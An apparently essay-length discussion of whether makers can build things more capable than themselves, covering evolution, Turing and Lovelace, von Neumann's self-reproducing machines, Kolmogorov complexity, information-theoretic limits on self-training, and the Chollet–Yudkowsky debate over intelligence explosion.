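In 1994 the biologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger estimated how long selection would need to produce an eye, an example Paley had emphasized. They began with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells and ended with an eye like a fish's, with a lens. This took 1,829 changes of 1 per cent each, which would multiply a measurement about 80 million times if applied to a single measurement (1.01¹⁸²⁹). Using cautious assumptions about inheritance and selection, they calculated that the changes would take fewer than 400,000 generations. Their estimate covers only the eye's shape and optics, not the origin of the light-sensitive cells or the parts of the brain that use the image.

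According to *Natural Induction*, Darwin showed that at least one natural process can produce adaptive organisation without a designer. This is enough to refute Paley's premise that only a designer could produce it. This doesn't disprove God's existence, and a believer can hold that God chose the laws under which selection works.

Natural selection is also a counterexample to the most general form of the ceiling claim, which covers every kind of maker. It has no intelligence, and it produced human intelligence. But it took more than three billion years, and its success doesn't show that people can build something more intelligent than themselves.

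### Making without knowing how

Robert Mackenzie Beverley ridiculed the idea that a process without knowledge could make anything intricate in *The Darwinian theory of the transmutation of species*, which he published anonymously in 1867 or 1868. The Darwin Correspondence Project describes him as a poet and controversialist. He complained that in Darwin's theory "Absolute Ignorance is the artificer", and said the whole theory came down to the claim that a perfect and beautiful machine can come about without anyone knowing how to make it.

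In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), the philosopher Daniel Dennett accepts this summary and thinks Darwin was right. On the older view, which Dennett calls the trickle-down theory of creation, everything comes from something more exalted than itself. In Darwin's bubble-up theory, complicated things develop from simpler ones.

Dennett says selection produces "competence without comprehension", the ability to do something well without understanding it. A caddis fly larva builds a sieve to catch food in water, and the sieve's design resembles that of a lobster trap. The people who make lobster traps understand most of the reasons for the design, though trial and error may account for some features. The reasons for the sieve's design are equally good, but the larva doesn't know them, and neither did anyone else when the design evolved.

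Dennett finds the same idea in Alan Turing's work on computing. Before electronic computers, a "computer" was a person who did calculations, and many had degrees in mathematics. In 1936 Turing showed that a machine could do the work by following simple rules for reading and writing symbols, without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett (2018), in *Comment on Schliesser*, calls Turing's idea and Darwin's "sibling species".

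Natural selection made the caddis fly's sieve without understanding anything, so the understanding version of the ceiling claim is false as a general rule. But Beverley's word "ignorance" is misleading, because although selection starts with no information about which designs will work, it gains that information from which organisms survive, much as Ashby's chess machine would from wins and losses.

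Critics such as the philosopher John Searle deny that competence of this kind can ever amount to real understanding. In an address on Information Philosopher, Dennett compares the scorn for "strong AI", the thesis that people can build real intelligence, to Beverley's scorn for Darwin. He argues that the more competent a machine becomes, the harder it is to deny that it comprehends anything. He also points out that cells are alive although their parts are not, and asks why comprehension could not come from parts that comprehend nothing. This comparison makes his view plausible but does not prove it. For most capacities the dispute doesn't matter, because a machine that beats its designer at chess has exceeded the designer's ability whether or not it understands the game.

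### Lovelace's remark and Turing's answers

Ada Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine can do whatever people "know how to order" it to do seems to make knowledge a requirement again, at least for machines that people program. Turing (1950) answered it in several ways in his paper on whether machines can think.

Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that nothing Lovelace knew about the Analytical Engine gave her reason to believe it could originate anything, but that this did not show it couldn't. The engine was a universal computer. With enough storage and speed, it could have imitated any other digital computer, including one that learns, if such a computer is possible.

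Turing replied to the objection that a machine can never do anything really new by saying that people may not either. He argued that nobody can be certain their original work did not grow from something a teacher told them, or follow from well-known principles.

Others say that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing said machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He expected critics to say the surprise came from his own mind, and answered that being surprised by a person or a book takes as much of a "creative mental act". That answer is fair, but surprise is weak evidence of originality because dice can also surprise people.

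Turing's diagnosis of the mistake is more convincing. He thought that philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. A puzzle from later in his paper shows why this is wrong. The task is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The question completely determines the answer, 81 = (8 + 1)², but most people have to search for it. Gödel's remark about creators and their creatures depends on the same assumption.

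Turing (1951), in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk on BBC radio, returned to Lovelace's remark that the machine can do *whatever* we know how to order it to do. He argued that this doesn't mean it can do *only* what we know how to order. Unless it has a fault, a machine does only what people order it to do, but they need not know what their orders will lead to, just as someone who plants a seed need not understand germination. Turing agreed that Lovelace's remark described how people used computers at the time, when a mathematician planned each calculation in advance.

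In his 1950 paper, Turing guessed that a program able to pass for a person in conversation would need about a billion binary digits. He could write about a thousand a day, so 60 people working at his rate would need about 50 years, provided they wasted nothing. He suggested that programmers instead write a simple program, something like a child's mind, and teach it. They could try several such programs and keep the ones that learned best. He compared this to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a way to correct it.

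He wrote that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it. He thought this made it strange to say that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do.

### Whether the result was already implicit in the maker

A defender of the ceiling claim can still say that whatever a machine does was implicit in its program, and therefore in its programmer. Turing rejected this description in *Can Digital Computers Think?* If a program led a machine to do something interesting that its programmers had not anticipated, he would say the machine had originated something. This could be just a disagreement about words, so it matters what "implicit" means.

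If the claim means that the maker already knew the result, it is testable and often false. The antenna engineers could not have drawn the winning design before the program found it.

The defender may mean only that the maker could have worked out the result, given enough time and paper. This is true in principle of any fixed program that takes no outside input. But a computer that performs a billion simple operations a second performs 3.6 trillion in an hour. A person doing one a second without stopping would need about 114,000 years to do the same, so no one actually has this ability.

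If a result counts as implicit in the maker just because it followed from what the maker did, then every parent deserves credit for whatever their children achieve. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, the sequel to his post on chess machines, Yudkowsky mocks the idea that a system must by definition be as smart as anything it builds, saying that Einstein's mother must then have been "one heck of a physicist".

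The defender can object that a mother does not design her child and that Einstein also learned from teachers and books. Both points are true, but by making them the defender concedes that something can cause a thing to exist without having all of that thing's abilities. The defender would then have to explain why designing something is different, especially when the designed machine also learns from other sources.

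Yudkowsky's other example is a strand of RNA that copies itself in a tidal pool. The strand's descendants may eventually form a whole planet's ecology. Even if that ecology was somehow implicit in the strand, it can do far more than the strand in a given time. Someone who credits makers with everything implicit in them would have to say that the strand was as good at physics as Einstein.

Suppose a company's staff build a machine and then take the same exam as it. If the machine gets a higher mark than all of them together, people who believed that no product could outperform its makers were wrong. People who say that everything in a product was implicit in its makers can say that the machine's mark was implicit in the staff, but they could have said the same if it had failed. Their view fits every possible result, so it gives no reason to expect people will never build a machine that surpasses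 them.

It may still matter for credit and blame. If a machine injures someone, its builders may be responsible even if they did not foresee it. But crediting a programmer with a machine's chess victory doesn't make him the better player.

To rule out any observable result, the defender would have to name a quantity that the maker passes on to the product and that cannot increase on the way. Energy comes close, but the maker, like the stoker, need not be its only source.

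## Whether complexity or information sets a ceiling

People who look for a quantity that sets the ceiling usually choose complexity or information. Mathematicians have proved that each of these, suitably defined, cannot increase under certain conditions. Anyone who claims there is a ceiling still has to show that the chosen quantity limits what a machine can do.

### Machines that build machines

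In the last of his 1949 lectures, which Arthur Burks edited for *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), John von Neumann asked whether a machine can build something more complicated than itself. He found that either answer can seem obvious. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another apparently has to contain a complete description of it and rules for assembling it. This suggests that products must be simpler than their makers. But living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and today's organisms descend from far simpler ones.

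Von Neumann used "complication" to mean how difficult and involved an object's operations are. He admitted that nobody knew how to measure this, so he counted the object's parts instead.

He imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts, such as girders, switches, "muscles" that contract, and tools that join or cut. A chain of girders serves as a written description. At each joint, a girder sticking out to the side means 1 and a bare joint means 0. The machine has three units:

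- A, the constructor, reads the description of any machine, uses it up and builds that machine.
- B, the copier, turns one description into two.
- C, the controller, runs the other two in the right order, then attaches a description to the new machine and releases it.

Let φ(X) be the description of a machine X. If the three units start with a description of themselves, reproduction goes like this:

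1. At the start there is (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).
2. B copies the description, which gives (A + B + C) and two copies of φ(A + B + C).
3. A uses up one copy to build a second (A + B + C).
4. C attaches the other copy to the new machine and lets it go.

The parent has now given its description away, so B must make a third copy if the parent is to reproduce again.

This scheme avoids the infinite regress that would arise if a description had to include a description of itself. Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, explains that A carries out the instructions in the machine's description, while B copies them without interpreting them. Living cells also do both, since they translate genes into proteins and copy the genes for their offspring. Von Neumann devised the scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

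To get a more complicated offspring, someone gives the three units the description φ(A + B + C + D), where D is any additional machine. The units then build A + B + C + D, although the parent has no D. If the parent's three units have 1,000,000 parts in total and D has 10,000, the offspring has 1,010,000. The parent and offspring each have the same description attached.

A sceptic can reply that the parent already had D, in the description it carried. Von Neumann conceded that a description of a machine is, on any reasonable view, as complex as the machine. The construction therefore shows that a maker can have fewer parts than its product, but it doesn't explain where a better description would come from.

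Part of von Neumann's answer was random change. A change in the part of the description that covers A, B or C usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce. But a change in the part for D produces a slightly different machine, D′, which later generations inherit. D′ may be better or worse than D, so improvement also requires some form of selection, as in Ashby's chess machine. One of von Neumann's five main questions was whether machines can progress from simple types to more complicated or efficient ones. He thought the question needed a clearer formulation, particularly of "efficiency". He seems to have stopped work on the manuscript in 1953.

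He concluded that machines with fewer than some minimum number of parts can produce only simpler machines. Above that threshold, machines can produce others as complicated as themselves or more so, and the growth in complexity can become "explosive". He guessed that the minimum was in the millions for machines made from a dozen or two kinds of simple part, but said he had no good estimate. Rocha stresses that the threshold concerns the ability to evolve, since a growing crystal also copies itself but never becomes more elaborate.

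Kevin Kelly suspects that inventing a superior mind takes some threshold level of intelligence. This differs from von Neumann's threshold, which concerns the ability to build whatever a description specifies. People with tools can follow a very wide range of building instructions, but they may or may not be able to write the instructions for a mind better than their own.

### Generation rank

Von Neumann never defined degeneration precisely. *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems* (Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy, 2011) did so with a measure called generation rank and proved a theorem about it. *On the Seeding of Self-Reproducing Systems* (Menezes and Kabamba, 2008), a report on how to start a colony of self-reproducing robots in space with as little cargo as possible, also gives the definitions.

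The theory starts with a set of machines, a set of resources and a rule for what each machine makes from each resource. M₀ contains all the machines, M₁ contains those that can make a machine, M₂ contains those that can make a machine in M₁, and so on. A machine in M₀ but not M₁ has rank 0, one in M₁ but not M₂ has rank 1, and one in every set has full rank.

Suppose a workshop can build a lathe, the lathe can build a drill, and the drill can only make holes. The drill has rank 0, the lathe 1 and the workshop 2. The lathe can't build another machine of rank 1, because its own rank would then be at least 2. For the same reason, the machines built by any machine without full rank always have a lower rank than it does. If the workshop could also build another workshop, it would have full rank and the line of machines could continue forever.

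Kabamba and colleagues applied the theory to a simulated robot arm that assembles copies of itself from parts. Small errors in placing the parts grew from one generation to the next until an arm could no longer build a working copy. When the arms sensed and corrected their errors, they kept reproducing. Whitworth's workmen avoided a similar decline by comparing plates with each other instead of just copying them.

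The theorem is sound, but rank counts only how many further generations of machines a machine can start. A chess program that builds nothing has rank 0, even if it beats the programmer who wrote it. The theory also treats the machines, the resources and what each machine can make as fixed, so a lathe's rank may change if someone finds a new way to use it.

### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

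The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of symbols x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits can print them. Changing the programming language changes K by no more than a fixed amount.

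Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the bound on what a program can add:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

Here f is a program, x is its input and c is a constant that depends on neither. A program that first produces x and then runs f on it will print f(x), so the shortest program that prints f(x) can't be longer than that one.

*Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky's blog post, describes and rejects an argument that uses this bound to show that a machine cannot improve itself without outside input:

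1. A closed system cannot produce anything with a greater Kolmogorov complexity than its own, apart from a small term.
2. A more capable program must have a greater Kolmogorov complexity than a less capable one.
3. So a closed system cannot produce a program more capable than itself.

Yudkowsky accepts the first line. He imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints the winner of a final competition. However intricate the winner looks, its Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than the program's, because running the program produces the winner.

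He rejects the second line of argument. Adding random bits to a program raises its Kolmogorov complexity, but random bits carry no information about how to solve a problem, as Julian Bigelow objected to Ashby.

In noughts and crosses, a worse player can be more complex than a better one. A programmer can write a perfect player in fewer than 500 characters of a language such as Python. The program tries every legal move, every reply and so on to the end of the game, then picks a move that leads to the best result it can force. From an empty board, it examines about 550,000 positions, including many repeats, which takes a few seconds at most.

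Suppose the programmer instead writes down the move he would make in each position. The game has 4,520 positions in which someone still has to move, so the list needs 4,520 digits even if he uses only one per move. The list also includes his mistakes. After an opening move in a corner, only a reply in the centre square avoids losing to a perfect opponent. If he would reply on a side square, a program that follows his list will lose to that opponent.

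The list also has a higher Kolmogorov complexity than the perfect search program because the list contains his mistakes. Suppose the list agrees with the program except for 100 mistakes that follow no pattern. A short description of the list would then consist of the program and a record of the mistakes. Identifying which 100 of the 4,520 positions he got wrong takes about 690 bits, and recording the wrong moves takes additional bits.

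The same kind of search could play perfect chess with a program not much longer. But examining chess's 10⁴⁰ or more positions at a billion a second would take over 3 × 10²³ years. Kolmogorov complexity does not account for running time, so by that measure this useless program is as good as one that finishes.

Robert J. Marks relies on a similar idealisation in *AI Just Needs a Bigger Truck!* He argues that algorithmic information theory, the field that studies Kolmogorov complexity, limits computers, and that Turing's 1930s machine could in principle do anything a fast computer does. He concludes that larger and faster computers will not start creating new ideas. He is right that speed does not make an uncomputable problem computable, but he does not say which theorem rules out new ideas.

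### Where complexity does set a limit

A better argument for the second line comes from the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program will ever stop. Turing proved that no program can solve it for every program. Yudkowsky describes a related result: if a program solves it for all programs up to a certain size, that size can't exceed the solver's own complexity by more than a small constant. A solver that handles larger programs may therefore need to be more complex.

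But greater complexity doesn't make a program a better solver. The result sets an upper limit on what a program of a given size can do, and Yudkowsky expects almost all programs to fall far short of it. He also doubts that opening a system to the outside world would help much with mathematics. Someone who saw a correct answer to a halting question written in the sky would have no reason to believe it unless they already had a way to check it.

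Prediction has a similar limit. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) proves that for some sequences, every simple program keeps making mistakes, so only complex programs can predict them. Other sequences have very high Kolmogorov complexity but are still easy to predict. For example, if a long random string repeats forever, a simple program can learn the string and then predict every later digit.

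A closed system faces a ceiling on the range of problems it can solve, even with unlimited time, but nothing places that ceiling at the level of human ability. Yudkowsky imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a universe where a civilisation far more advanced than ours develops. That civilisation would be far better at mathematics than a human programmer, yet the programmer would have a far greater Kolmogorov complexity than the whole civilisation, because identifying one particular brain takes many more than 400 bits.

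Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes computing time into account. They consider only programs that run within a time limit, and look for the one that gives the shortest description of some data, counting both the length of the program and the randomness it leaves unexplained. That program's length is the data's "epiplexity", which represents the structure that a learner with limited computing power could extract.

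In one experiment, researchers trained language models (AI systems that predict sequences of symbols) to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a simple rule. Rule 15 produced patterns so simple that the models had little to learn, and the output of Rule 30 was effectively noise to the models. Rule 54 produced a large amount of structure that the models could learn, although, like the other two, it takes only eight bits to specify.

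In another experiment, a program generated sequences of eight symbols using a table of probabilities, and the researchers hid part of the table from the model. The model learned to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence, which the program never had to do because it had the whole table. This is a counterexample to the content version of the ceiling claim, if "content" means the methods used to make the data. But Finzi and colleagues point out that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, not whether that structure will help with a particular task.

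### The data-processing inequality

Mutual information, I(X;Y), measures how many bits knowing one quantity tells someone about another on average. If Z depends on X only through Y, the data-processing inequality gives

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

If a product can learn about a fact only through what its maker knows or has recorded, it can't have more information about that fact than the maker supplied. For example, a diagnostic program that works only from a doctor's notes may infer a fever from the recorded symptoms, but it can't have more information about the patient's temperature than the notes contain. This limit no longer applies if the doctor connects a thermometer to the program.

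Even when the inequality applies, a product can make better use of the maker's information than the maker has. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) illustrates this with a list in which one item is marked. Suppose an astronomer has 1,024 photographs, one of which shows a comet, but hasn't looked at any of them. The photographs contain the 10 bits needed to identify the right one (log₂ 1,024). A machine that checks them starts with 0 bits, has gained an average of 5.5 bits by the time it has checked half, and has all 10 once it has checked every photograph. It can then identify the comet photograph, which the astronomer still can't, and the inequality holds because the information was already in the photographs.

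AI researchers apply the inequality to models that train on their own output. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues that, without outside input, a round of this training cannot increase the model's information about the ability being trained. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) adds that limited samples and approximation errors usually reduce that information. In one case, a judge's standard shifted along with the model, and the judge kept giving plausible criticism while quality collapsed.

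Zenil and colleagues explain why such a loop does not tend to improve. A model trained to match its own output fits that output best by not changing. When it trains on a finite number of samples, its output also becomes less varied. In their simplest model, each round draws N samples and uses their frequencies as the new probabilities, which reduces a standard measure of diversity by 1/N of its value on average. With 100 samples per round, about 37 per cent of the original diversity is left after 100 rounds (0.99¹⁰⁰).

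A small amount of outside data can prevent this. Ignoring sampling noise, the model's initial error still shrinks towards zero if outside data make up half of the first update, a third of the second, a quarter of the third and so on. The correction can come from a measurement, a failed experiment or a program that checks proofs instead of from people.

Zenil and colleagues do not count self-play in chess as a closed loop, because the rules and the definition of a win do not depend on what the program learns. The inequality has little bearing on chess in any case. The best move in a position follows from the rules, so finding it requires no new observation of the world. A program that has the rules needs only enough computing time to work out their consequences. The same is true of proving theorems from fixed axioms.

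*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a research review, describes the formal results against self-training as some of the strongest in the field. But it notes that none of them caps what limited self-improvement can achieve when people direct it, and says that leading AI companies arguably already work this way.

### The "no free lunch" theorems

David Wolpert and William Macready proved one of the "no free lunch" theorems, which is that all search methods do equally well on average over all possible problems, after any given number of tests. A problem here is any way of assigning scores to a finite set of options. The theorem gives each assignment equal weight and assumes that no method tests the same option twice.

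A small case shows why. Each of three boxes contains either a 0 or a 1, so there are eight possible arrangements. A searcher wants to find a 1 and may open two boxes. Whichever two he opens, both contain 0 in two of the eight arrangements, so he succeeds in the other six. Looking in the first box before choosing the second doesn't help, because he learns nothing from it about the other two.

Now suppose the numbers never decrease from left to right, so only 000, 001, 011 and 111 are possible. A searcher who opens the right-hand box first finds a 1 immediately in three of the four arrangements, while one who starts on the left does so in only one. The first searcher does better because his method suits how the numbers are arranged.

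In his 2002 book *No Free Lunch*, William Dembski, a mathematician and advocate of intelligent design, used the theorems to argue that Darwinian evolution can't produce complex design without guidance. He and Marks later measured the help a search gets as "active information", log₂(q/p), where p is the probability that a blind search succeeds and q is the probability that the assisted search does. For example, if one of 1,024 squares hides a prize and a method finds it on the first try half the time, the active information is log₂ 512, or 9 bits.

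They also argued that this help must have a source. If someone picks a search method at random from all possible methods, the chance that it succeeds with probability q or better is at most p/q, the inverse of the improvement from p to q. Here that is 1 in 512. Dembski and Marks take this to mean that a successful evolutionary program only returns information that its programmer put in.

The geneticist Joe Felsenstein and the mathematician Olle Häggström replied in 2007 that real problems are not a uniform random draw from all possible problems. In a typical problem drawn that way, changing one letter of an animal's DNA would be as harmful, on average, as scrambling all of it. In reality most small changes have small effects, as with the bends in the antenna's wire, so selection can build on partial successes.

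Dembski and Marks can answer that this regularity in nature also needs an explanation. They may be right to ask why the universe has the laws it has, but that doesn't support the claim of a ceiling, because every maker can use those laws without having created or even understood them. The antenna engineers may have given their program a great deal of active information by Dembski and Marks's measure, but they didn't know which bends would work.

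The theorems apply to people as much as to machines. Averaged over all possible problems, a human expert would search no better than a program that guesses without repeating itself. If this average set a ceiling on ability, it would put experts, beginners and machines at the same level. People differ in ability on real problems because those problems have structure, and machines can use that structure too.

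### Which bounds are real

All the results in the table are mathematically valid under the stated conditions. The table omits von Neumann's threshold of millions of parts because it was an estimate.

| Result | Conditions | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Generation rank | Fixed machines, resources and products | How many generations of machines can follow |
| Kolmogorov bound | Any program, counting all its input | The length of the output's shortest description |
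| Halting and prediction limits | Any program, however fast | The range of problems one program can handle |
| Data-processing inequality | No access to a fact except through the maker | Information about that fact |
| "No free lunch" theorems | Every possible problem has equal weight | Average success over all those problems |

The data-processing inequality comes closest to showing that the maker's limits cap what can be built. It implies that people could not build a sealed machine that held more information about distant planets than their own records contain. They could still give the machine a telescope, or build one that finds a planet in records no astronomer has had time to read.

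## Whether the comparison carries over to intelligence

The best reason to doubt that intelligence is like strength is that designers use their intelligence to design a thinking machine, but don't use their muscles to design a crane. A limit on their intelligence may therefore also limit the machine's.

Suppose for now that a single number I measures the designer's intelligence, and let B(I) be the intelligence of the best machine he can build. Doubling a designer's strength wouldn't let him build a stronger crane, but B probably does rise with I. The ceiling claim, however, requires B(I) ≤ I, and B can rise with I while exceeding it. If B(I) were 2I, for example, smarter designers would build smarter machines, and every machine would still be smarter than its designer. Kevin Kelly's frog suggests that B(I) is less than I when I is low. His threshold is the point, if there is one, where B(I)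 overtakes I, and the objection doesn't show whether people are above or below it.

Accuracy is a closer comparison to intelligence than strength is, because Whitworth's workmen used their own hands and eyes to make plates flatter than they could judge by hand and eye alone. To do this they needed a test that showed their errors, and the designer of a thinking machine needs one too.

### Stating a goal and testing for it

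Ashby thought he could prove that such a test is enough. In his essay on amplifying intelligence, in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, he states the principle behind his Homeostat as a theorem: if a testing device disturbs a system whenever the system lacks the property the designer wants, and the system settles permanently, then it must have that property. He concluded that machines built this way "are not bounded by the powers of their designers".

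His theorem applies only if the system settles, though. It doesn't show that the system ever will, which is why he spent the rest of the essay on how long a search takes. It also assumes that the designer can state the property and build something that detects it. Both are easy for a win at chess and much harder for good judgment in general.

A patient can choose a doctor far better at medicine than he is by comparing how many people each doctor cures, even if he can't follow their reasoning. This works because doctors treat many patients and the results often come quickly. A parent comparing two theories of child-rearing has only a few children and must wait 20 years to see the results.

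When results are this slow, designers may have to rely on human opinion, whose limits can then cap what they build. Suppose an examiner's answer key is wrong on four of 100 questions. A candidate who answers every question correctly scores 96, while one who learned the examiner's mistakes from the same textbook scores 100. If the candidates were machines, a designer who chose by score would pick the worse one. The examiner could reduce the problem by reading the first candidate's reasons on the four disputed questions, since people can often recognise a good argument that they couldn't have found themselves. But he would still miss any correct answer whose reasons he couldn't follow.

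### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, published an essay in 2017 called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He disputed the prediction that an AI slightly more capable than people would design a better AI, which would design a better one still, until machines were far more capable than people. He argued that one person cannot design intelligence in one lifetime, because otherwise someone among the billions who have lived would already have done it.

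A comment in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum discussion of the essay, objects that this reasoning counts against solving any unsolved problem. The day before the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, someone could have used it to argue that nobody would ever fly a powered aeroplane. Most of the billions of people who had lived by then never had a chance to try, because they had no petrol engines. Similarly, most of the people in Chollet's count lived before computers.

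Chollet could accept much of this, because he mainly claims that inventions come from civilisation and not from single brains. Yudkowsky quotes the essay at length in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chollet points out that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read and would have met few intellectual challenges. He also says that people with exceptionally high IQs don't solve proportionally exceptional problems. He concludes that people's surroundings now limit their intelligence more than their brains do.

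Chollet says civilisation may eventually produce artificial brains more intelligent than any single person's, so he doesn't claim that human limits cap what humanity as a whole can build. He denies only that such a brain could then build a better one by itself, since he thinks a person couldn't either.

Yudkowsky replies that differences between people reveal little about what a very different mind could do. Human brains all have nearly the same design, and Einstein's was not 100 times as large as other people's or 10,000 times as fast. He argues that the failure of the smartest chimpanzees to build rockets doesn't show that no human can walk on the Moon. Chollet could answer that civilisation took people to the Moon. But chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn engineering, so the brain matters too.

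Yudkowsky also questions how well brains work together. In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum, guided by four strong players. Yudkowsky blames the slowness of human speech, which makes it hard for people to combine their thinking. But this was only one game, and chess suits a talented individual. Nobody could make a modern computer chip alone from raw materials. His other example is a program that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed what people had learned about the game over many centuries.

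In the blog post *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, Boaz (2017) agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains an individual's influence on history. But he argues that a simulated population of average people would speed up science if it were larger and faster than the real one. If he is right, the importance of civilisation doesn't limit machines to the human level, because many copies of an AI could also divide up work and share what they learned.

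A machine can be compared with a person or with an organised group, and the right choice depends on the decision being made. A hospital considering a program to read X-rays should compare it with the one or two radiologists who would otherwise read them. Someone who wants to know whether machines could carry on science without people should compare them with all the world's laboratories. Both sides should have the tools they would normally use, since the hospital would learn little from testing a radiologist without reference books.

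Chollet's emphasis on civilisation also makes the ceiling claim less restrictive. If civilisation is the maker, a product could be less capable than its maker and still far more capable than any person.

### The many dimensions of intelligence

Kelly objects to the comparison itself in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium). He argues that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. He says nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but is much worse than people at other mental tasks.

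He is right that an overall ranking depends on how much each ability counts. Suppose a machine scores 9 out of 10 in mathematics, 9 in chess and 2 in comforting the bereaved, while a person scores 5, 5 and 8. With equal weights, the machine leads 20 to 18. If comforting counts double, the person leads 26 to 22.

Comparing a person and a machine at chess, however, doesn't require an overall ranking. The ceiling claim concerns one capacity at a time, so it can be false for chess and true for comforting the bereaved. "Smarter than humans" also has a clear meaning when a machine outscores every person at every task. If the machine scored 9 at everything and no person scored above 8 at anything, it would come first however the tasks were weighted.

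Kelly doubts that anyone will build such a machine. He says engineers can't optimise every dimension at once, so a general-purpose mind will lose to specialised ones. He points out that machines as a class can beat a person's physical achievements, but no single machine beats an average person at everything.

This trade-off is less severe for software than for physical machines. An engineer can't fit a crane inside a fast aircraft without making the aircraft slower, but one computer can store a thousand specialised programs and run whichever one suits the task. The computer would still need a way to select the right program. Some work, such as running a hospital, also requires many abilities at once and doesn't divide neatly into tasks for specialised programs.

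Kelly also says that people don't have general-purpose minds. Yudkowsky answers a similar claim by Chollet with an example that shows how one method can be more general than another without being perfectly general. Three predictors watch a series of coin tosses:

- The first always gives heads a 73 per cent chance.
- The second uses Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2).
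- The third is a person who can also spot patterns.

If the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, the first predictor is right from the start. The second starts at 50 per cent, and after 73 heads and 27 tails it gives 74/102, or about 72.5 per cent. But the second predictor can also learn any other fixed chance of heads, which the first cannot. If the tosses keep repeating heads, tails, tails, the second predictor settles near one third, while the person soon predicts almost every toss correctly. Each predictor can handle a wider range of coins than the one before, and a machine could similarly handle a wider range of problems than people can.

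People can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no one can have a skill for buying winning lottery tickets, so there isn't room above people at every task. But a reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten argues in a comment that wherever performance varies, it is natural to assume that it can exceed the human level. Evolution favoured whatever helped people pass on their genes, so it would be a strange coincidence if people had also reached the maximum at some particular task. This argument is strong for mental arithmetic, which hardly affected anyone's survival until recently. It is weaker for recognising faces, which mattered a great deal, though even there evolution would not have favoured more skill than was useful.

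### An IQ of a million

Ashby got an IQ of a million by multiplying an average IQ of 100 by 10,000, the ratio of a workman's engine power to his muscle power. His figure shows what can go wrong when people treat intelligence as a single quantity.

Horsepower can be multiplied in this way because it has a true zero and because amounts of it add up. Two engines of 500 horsepower deliver 1,000 between them, but two people with IQs of 100 don't have a combined IQ of 200. Psychologists set the average score for each age group at 100 and make each standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's results vary, worth 15 points. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the number of people who score above each level is:

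- 130: about 1 in 44
- 145: about 1 in 740
- 160: about 1 in 32,000
- 200: about 1 in 76 billion

Only about eight billion people are alive, so the IQ scale would probably put nobody above 200, however able the best of them were. Human intellectual powers may well be as limited as human muscles, but Ashby's evidence for this, a graph of IQ scores that was empty above 200, doesn't show it. If everyone became ten times as good at solving problems, psychologists would reset the average to 100 and the graph would look the same.

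An IQ of a million would be more than 66,000 standard deviations above average. For even one person to be expected to reach it, the population would have to be so large that writing out its size would take about 965 million digits. Older tests divided a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplied by 100. By that method, a 20-year-old with an IQ of a million would have a mental age of 200,000.

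Other measures of performance, such as speed and accuracy, can be compared as ratios. A computer can find a telephone number 10,000 times as fast as a person, or make a ten-thousandth as many errors in arithmetic, without being 10,000 times as intelligent.

### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that mathematics rules out a machine with human-level general intelligence. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they said that no mathematical model can capture how people behave in a dialogue, so no program can reproduce it, and that a machine that can't converse as people do would lack general intelligence. They extended the argument in a book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and answer objections to it in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026).

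They distinguish "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, from "complex systems", such as living things. Complex systems change over time, depend on their surroundings and never settle into equilibrium. Many are also non-ergodic, meaning that what happens to one system over time can differ from the average across many systems.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a bet described by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability.

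- Average across players: (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5 per cent a round
- Typical result for one player over time: √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95, a loss of about 5 per cent a round

If many players start with £1, their average wealth after 100 rounds should be about £131, but a typical player will have half a penny. The average is so high because a few players win enormous sums. Landgrebe and Smith add that real complex systems are much less regular than this bet.

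Landgrebe and Smith then apply the idea to machine learning. A program that learns from examples reduces its average error on a sample of past cases. Good results on the sample guarantee good results later only if the later cases come from the same distribution, meaning each kind of case remains as common as before. They argue that human behaviour and its surroundings keep changing, so no sample is adequate.

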